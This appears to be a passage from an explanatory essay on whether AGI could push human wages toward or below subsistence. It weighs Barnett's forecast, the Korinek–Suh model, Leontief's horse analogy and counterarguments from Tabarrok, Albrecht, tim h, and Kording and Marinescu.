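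A one-time improvement in general productivity would not permanently raise the wage above 0.14. It would make machines more profitable, so households would build more of them until the return fell back to 14%. Population growth held wages down in a similar way before the Industrial Revolution. Korinek and Suh expect automated research to bring rapid progress and fixed factors to eventually limit it, but they don't model the two together.

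### The case for wages below subsistence

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (January 2025), Barnett roughly guessed that human wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. By subsistence he means the bare minimum needed to sustain human life.

His argument treats AGIs as additional workers. Adding workers lowers the wage unless capital and technology keep up, and AGIs could multiply much faster than the things they work with. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would be a huge undertaking. Physical capital could therefore be the scarce input that holds wages down in the short run, while land and energy would do so in the long run.

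In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence, because people would starve and labor would become scarcer. AGIs remove this floor because they can keep working at any wage that covers their own running costs, which Barnett expects to be lower than a person's for the same output. He imagines AGIs bidding up the price of land to make room for computer hardware, which makes food too expensive for people to buy with their wages.

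The main reply is that AGIs would also speed up innovation. Barnett accepts that this could keep wages steady or raise them for many years, as innovation has done since the Industrial Revolution. A calculation with his type of production function suggests that the reply is strong. Suppose labor receives 60% of income, capital 30% and land 10%. If the number of workers, including AGIs, grows tenfold while capital stays the same, the wage falls by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls by only 21%, which a 26% improvement in technology would offset. Scarce land alone would cut wages by 90% only if labor and capital both grew ten-billion-fold without any technical progress.

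Land could matter much sooner if other inputs can't easily replace it, because its share of income would then rise as it became scarcer. Trammell notes that natural resources now receive a fairly small share of income and considers their effect weak as long as the economy isn't too different from today's.

Barnett answers that innovation can't continue forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to expect growth to stop eventually, but it doesn't help much in predicting the next 20 or 100 years. He thinks technology is still far from its limits. His 1 in 3 chance within 20 years therefore rests mostly on AGIs multiplying faster than factories and infrastructure, but AGIs could help build those as well.

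Benzell is more optimistic. He gave a 70% chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than today, and moved to 71% after reading Restrepo's paper.

Barnett stresses that his forecast is about wages, not welfare. People could live well on dividends, government benefits or charity even if their work earned almost nothing. Trammell expects most people's income to come from investments or redistribution eventually, even if wages stay high. He adds that full automation might make redistribution easier, because taxing robots doesn't make them work less.

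## Whether people can be replaced as horses were

Working horses are the standard example of labor that became worth less than its upkeep. Korinek and Suh don't use the comparison, which goes back to Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1973. The earliest firm date for it is 1979, though later writers give 1952, 1966 or 1983. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, from 1979, Leontief used horses to show a flaw in productivity statistics. If a farm's harvest stays the same while tractors replace its horses, output per remaining horse keeps rising until the last horse goes, even though each horse is becoming less worth keeping.

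Leontief added that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. But four years later he told Time magazine, "Human workers will go the way of the horse" (Alexander 1983, *The New Economy*). A former French finance minister replied that people can adjust.

So far the minister has been right. In *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an economist who posts on the forum LessWrong as tim h points out that US unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has mostly been far lower since, and that median real wages haven't fallen. But tim h takes the comparison seriously, because horses also kept their jobs through a series of new technologies before they lost them.

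### A long boom before the collapse

The canals that England began building around 1750 made transport cheaper, which led people to ship far more goods. Some people had expected demand for horses to fall, since a horse can tow about 50 times as much on water as it can pull in a cart. Railways displaced horses more directly. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

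Korinek and Suh's model has the same pattern in its first phase, when automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable. For horses, that pattern ended when the internal combustion engine took over the remaining tasks too. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and was below two million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms*, quoted on The Geography of Transport Systems' page *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have stayed employed, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed".

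According to Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026), the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960 it was about 85% below its peak. The change took decades. A 1915 tractor sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs, and in 1940 most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

### The ceiling and the floor

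Clark's remark involves two costs that people often conflate when they compare workers to horses. The replication cost is the most an employer will pay, and the subsistence cost is the least on which a horse can be kept. Horses were replaced when their replication cost fell below their subsistence cost.

Korinek and Suh model the fall in wages but not the cost of living. People in their economy supply the same amount of labor at any wage, so a wage of 0.50 doesn't show whether a worker can afford food. Barnett's forecast of wages below subsistence needs an additional claim about the cost of living.

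An example from tim h shows how the two quantities interact. In a day, a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A horse therefore saves a fifth of a tractor-day by plowing but only a tenth by hauling, so plowing is its comparative advantage, the work it does best relative to the tractor.

Now suppose a tractor costs $20 a day and a horse costs $3 a day to keep. The horse saves $4 by plowing, so the farmer keeps it. If the cost of a tractor falls to $10 a day, the horse saves only $2 and the farmer is better off without it. Its comparative advantage is the same as before. (Restrepo's wage formula works the same way, with compute in place of tractors.)

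Many arguments that people will always have work rely on comparative advantage. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, made one in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025). He argued that over the past three centuries, workers of below-average ability have come to compete with hundreds of millions of abler people, and that their incomes rose because the two groups specialized and traded. Charles Dillon replied that comparative advantage determines who does which task but not what anyone gets paid. AGI also differs from Tabarrok's precedent because machines might drive the price of labor far below a human cost of living. Abler people can't, since they need about as much food and housing as anyone else.

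### What cheap hay did not fix

Horse feed became cheaper as tractors spread, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. This lowered the amount a horse's work had to be worth to cover its upkeep, which should have helped keep horses in use.

A reader of tim h's post pointed out that a horse could plow as much in 1930 as in 1910, so if feed was its only cost, the market value of its work must have fallen by more than the price of hay. tim h suggested that the other costs of keeping a horse were probably decisive, namely shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, none of which tractors made cheaper. If feed was half of the $3 in the example, halving its price would cut the total only to $2.25, still more than the $2 the horse saves. If these other costs were decisive, Clark's line about feed is too simple an explanation.

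As tim h concedes, this weakens the analogy. Tractors lowered the cost of only one part of a horse's upkeep, while AGI could make food, housing, medicine and care all cheaper. People's wages, measured in machines, could then fall a long way without falling below subsistence. Land is an exception, because AGI can't produce more of it.

Leontief had also considered the floor, in a 1983 chapter that Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. He wrote that smaller rations of oats could delay a horse's replacement, just as wage cuts had sometimes delayed the replacement of workers. But he expected tractors to keep improving without limit, and a horse's rations can be cut only so far.

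### Whether people and AI are perfect substitutes

Tabarrok returned to the subject in *What About The Horses?* (2025), mainly to answer Barnett and readers who had brought up horses. He argues that the engine was a nearly perfect substitute for horses, and that AI won't be one for people. He stresses that a perfect substitute must replace the same number of workers in every task, and that doing every task better isn't enough. An AI that can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists is therefore not a perfect substitute.

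Tabarrok doesn't discuss Korinek and Suh, but the objection applies to their model. They assume machines and people are equally productive in every automated task, which is the fixed exchange rate he finds implausible. He also cites evidence from labor economics that even workers with and without a college degree are imperfect substitutes.

However, uneven exchange rates don't remove the ceiling on wages. The tractor in tim h's example replaces five horses at plowing and ten at hauling, so it is an imperfect substitute by Tabarrok's definition, but it still puts horses out of work. Likewise, a person working alongside Tabarrok's AI would choose economics, where an hour of their work replaces half an hour of the AI's. If the AI costs $1 an hour to run, the person's work is worth 50 cents an hour. Unevenness helps people a lot only if machines can't do some valuable task or can do it only at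 great expense. Tabarrok grants that people could produce more alongside AI and still earn less, if the price of what they make falls faster than their output rises.

Brian Albrecht, an economist who writes the newsletter Economic Forces, instead disputes the assumption of perfect substitution. He accepts that a perfect substitute with any cost advantage would take over completely, but says that this conclusion depends entirely on the assumption. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a response to Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he calls a labor share of zero a "knife-edge". It requires either perfect substitution or capital that grows forever, and that growth is harder to sustain if rapid progress makes last year's machines obsolete.

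The second condition matters less for wages than for the labor share. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, full automation leads to endless growth only if depreciation stays below 46% a year, and obsolescence could conceivably push depreciation above that. But the wage would be 0.50 either way. Albrecht also writes that perfect substitution makes labor worthless, whereas in Korinek and Suh's model it makes a worker worth as much as the machine that could do the same job.

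In *Getting Korea's Narrative Right*, the think tank ITIF makes a similar complaint about Restrepo's paper and about a Korean institute that drew policy conclusions from it. It calls the automation of all tasks an "extreme and implausible assumption" and notes that automation has never reduced the total number of jobs. The historical record is weak support, since anyone could have said the same about English horses in 1900. ITIF's point that technology spreads slowly and unevenly is stronger, because delay gives capital time to accumulate, which keeps wages up for longer. Still, the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model doesn't require full automation.

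### Better tools and new jobs

Tabarrok also argues that people can use new technology and capital, while horses "can't drive a tractor". Farmers still earn a living even though food has become very cheap, because each farmer produces much more.

The contrast with horses is overstated. Canals, rails and better roads were capital that made horses more productive, and canals did so by a factor of 50. Then investors found a better use for their money than equipping horses. One of tim h's readers adds that surroundings can also become less suited to a worker. Cities, for example, rebuilt their roads for cars and no longer have anywhere to tie up a horse. Similarly, a person whose job is largely communicating with colleagues might find it harder to do when nearly all of them are AIs.

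In the comments, tim h sketches a model of the choice investors face, similar to Trammell's model in which people lose their tools to machines. Capital can equip people or go into robots that work alone. If labor receives two-thirds of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, the wage grows at the rate

$$g_w = 1.5\,g_h - 0.5\,g_r$$

where g_h is the yearly improvement in technology that people use and g_r is the improvement in robots. Wages hold steady if the first is a third of the second. If robots improve by 10% a year and people's technology by 1.5%, wages fall by about 2.75% a year and halve in 25 years. If people's technology improves by 5%, wages rise by 2.5% a year. So Tabarrok could be right, but it takes more than people being able to use tools.

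He also expects people to invent new work, perhaps running companies or research labs staffed by AIs. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs recombine old elementary tasks. Running a company involves setting goals, reading reports and choosing between options, and AGI by definition can do all of these. The history of horses fits their answer well. Carting goods from a railway station was a new job, but it consisted of pulling loads over short distances, which a good enough engine could do.

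Albrecht replies to arguments of this kind that "a job is more than a task list". Customers have to trust whoever does the work, someone has to be liable for mistakes, and organizations take time to change. In surgery or aviation, where one error can destroy the value of everything else, a supervised machine may be worth more than a cheaper unsupervised one. But a human supervisor has to add more value than their wage. If another AI catches errors just as well, only law or customers' preferences would keep the person in the job, as with the judges and priests in Korinek and Suh's extension.

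### Where the savings get spent

The third argument rests on preferences. Horses didn't own the tractors, and the people who did spent their gains on things that horses couldn't provide. Tabarrok expects the owners of AI, by contrast, to spend much of their new income on services from other people.

Albrecht develops this into an accounting argument. Whenever AI makes something cheaper, buyers have money left over, which they then spend. Demand for human labor would vanish only if no purchase involved a person at any stage of its supply chain. Suppose 85% of spending goes to products made entirely without people, and human labor makes up at least 30% of the value of the rest, such as elder care and live performance. The labor share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%.

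If labor's share is 60% today, total output would have to grow 13-fold for total wages to return to today's level. That would take about 130 years at 2% growth a year, but only 16 years at the 18% a year that Korinek and Suh simulate after full automation. Demand for horses never fell to zero either. There was always some wage at which all of them could have worked, so people might not be able to live on what they earn even if demand for their work stays above zero.

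Albrecht's evidence that spending will keep flowing to people is mostly historical. In 1929 most US consumer spending went to goods, while today about two-thirds goes to services, where labor receives a larger share of income. He cites research attributing over three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. But these services needed people throughout the period, so the figures can't show whether customers valued human company or just wanted haircuts and medical care. He also describes an experiment that addresses this more directly, in which exclusivity raised the value of human-made artwork by 44% and of AI-generated artwork by only 21%.

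Trammell doubts that such preferences will be enough, as Albrecht acknowledges. AI will keep inventing products that compete for people's money and time, and scarce things such as beachfront land will compete for the money that rich people spend on exclusivity. Trammell compares human services to the original Coca-Cola, whose share of the soda market fell from half to below 20% as new drinks appeared, even though many people remained loyal to it.

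Korinek and Suh's model can't settle this dispute because its economy produces a single final good, so spending can't shift from one product to another. The horses that still have jobs give Tabarrok and Albrecht some support. Racing and pony rides survive because customers want an actual horse, but they employ far fewer horses than farming and transport did.

### The limits of intelligence without bodies

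In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings working paper, Kording and Marinescu (2025) object to Korinek and Suh's assumption that machines substitute for people equally well in every automated task. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which requires physical presence. AI can take over all intelligence work, but machines replace people much less easily in physical work.

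Since production needs both physical and intelligence work, adding only intelligence helps less and less. AI might write excellent teaching materials, for example, but a class of young children still needs a teacher in the room. With the harmonic mean from Korinek and Suh's simulations, output is 1 when physical and intelligence work are both 1. If physical work stays at 1, nine times as much intelligence raises output to 1.8, and no amount would raise it above 2.

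In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall, because people who lose intelligence work crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages instead rise and then level off. In their model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs is shrinking, a condition statisticians could test for now.

Korinek and Suh anticipated part of the objection. They argue that physical work is hard to automate largely because of the computation it requires, and that progress in robotics will probably affect manual jobs much as AI affects cognitive ones. If so, Kording and Marinescu describe a stage on the way to full automation. It could last a long time, because someone has to build the robots even after the software to control them exists. But if robots eventually become cheap and capable enough, demand for physical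 work will no longer protect people's wages.

### Owners and voters

Even if machines replaced human labor as they replaced horses, people could still live on other income because, unlike horses, they can own capital. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee make this point in an essay that DeLong (2015) excerpted in *Must-Read*.

With Korinek and Suh's numbers, full automation cuts the wage from 1.40 to 0.50 and raises the return on a unit of capital from 0.16 to 0.50, so a worker who owns about 2.65 units breaks even. The capital stock is fixed at 4.6 units per worker, so 2.65 units is 58% of the average holding, and an equal distribution would leave everyone better off. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee warn that ownership of capital has always been very unequal and has become more so.

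Unlike horses, people without capital can still vote. Leontief wrote in 1983 that if horses had been able to join a political party, the country could have put its 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture at public expense. For people, he proposed shorter working hours and government payments on top of wages. He advised against raising hourly pay to make up for the lost hours, because that would give employers a stronger reason to buy machines.
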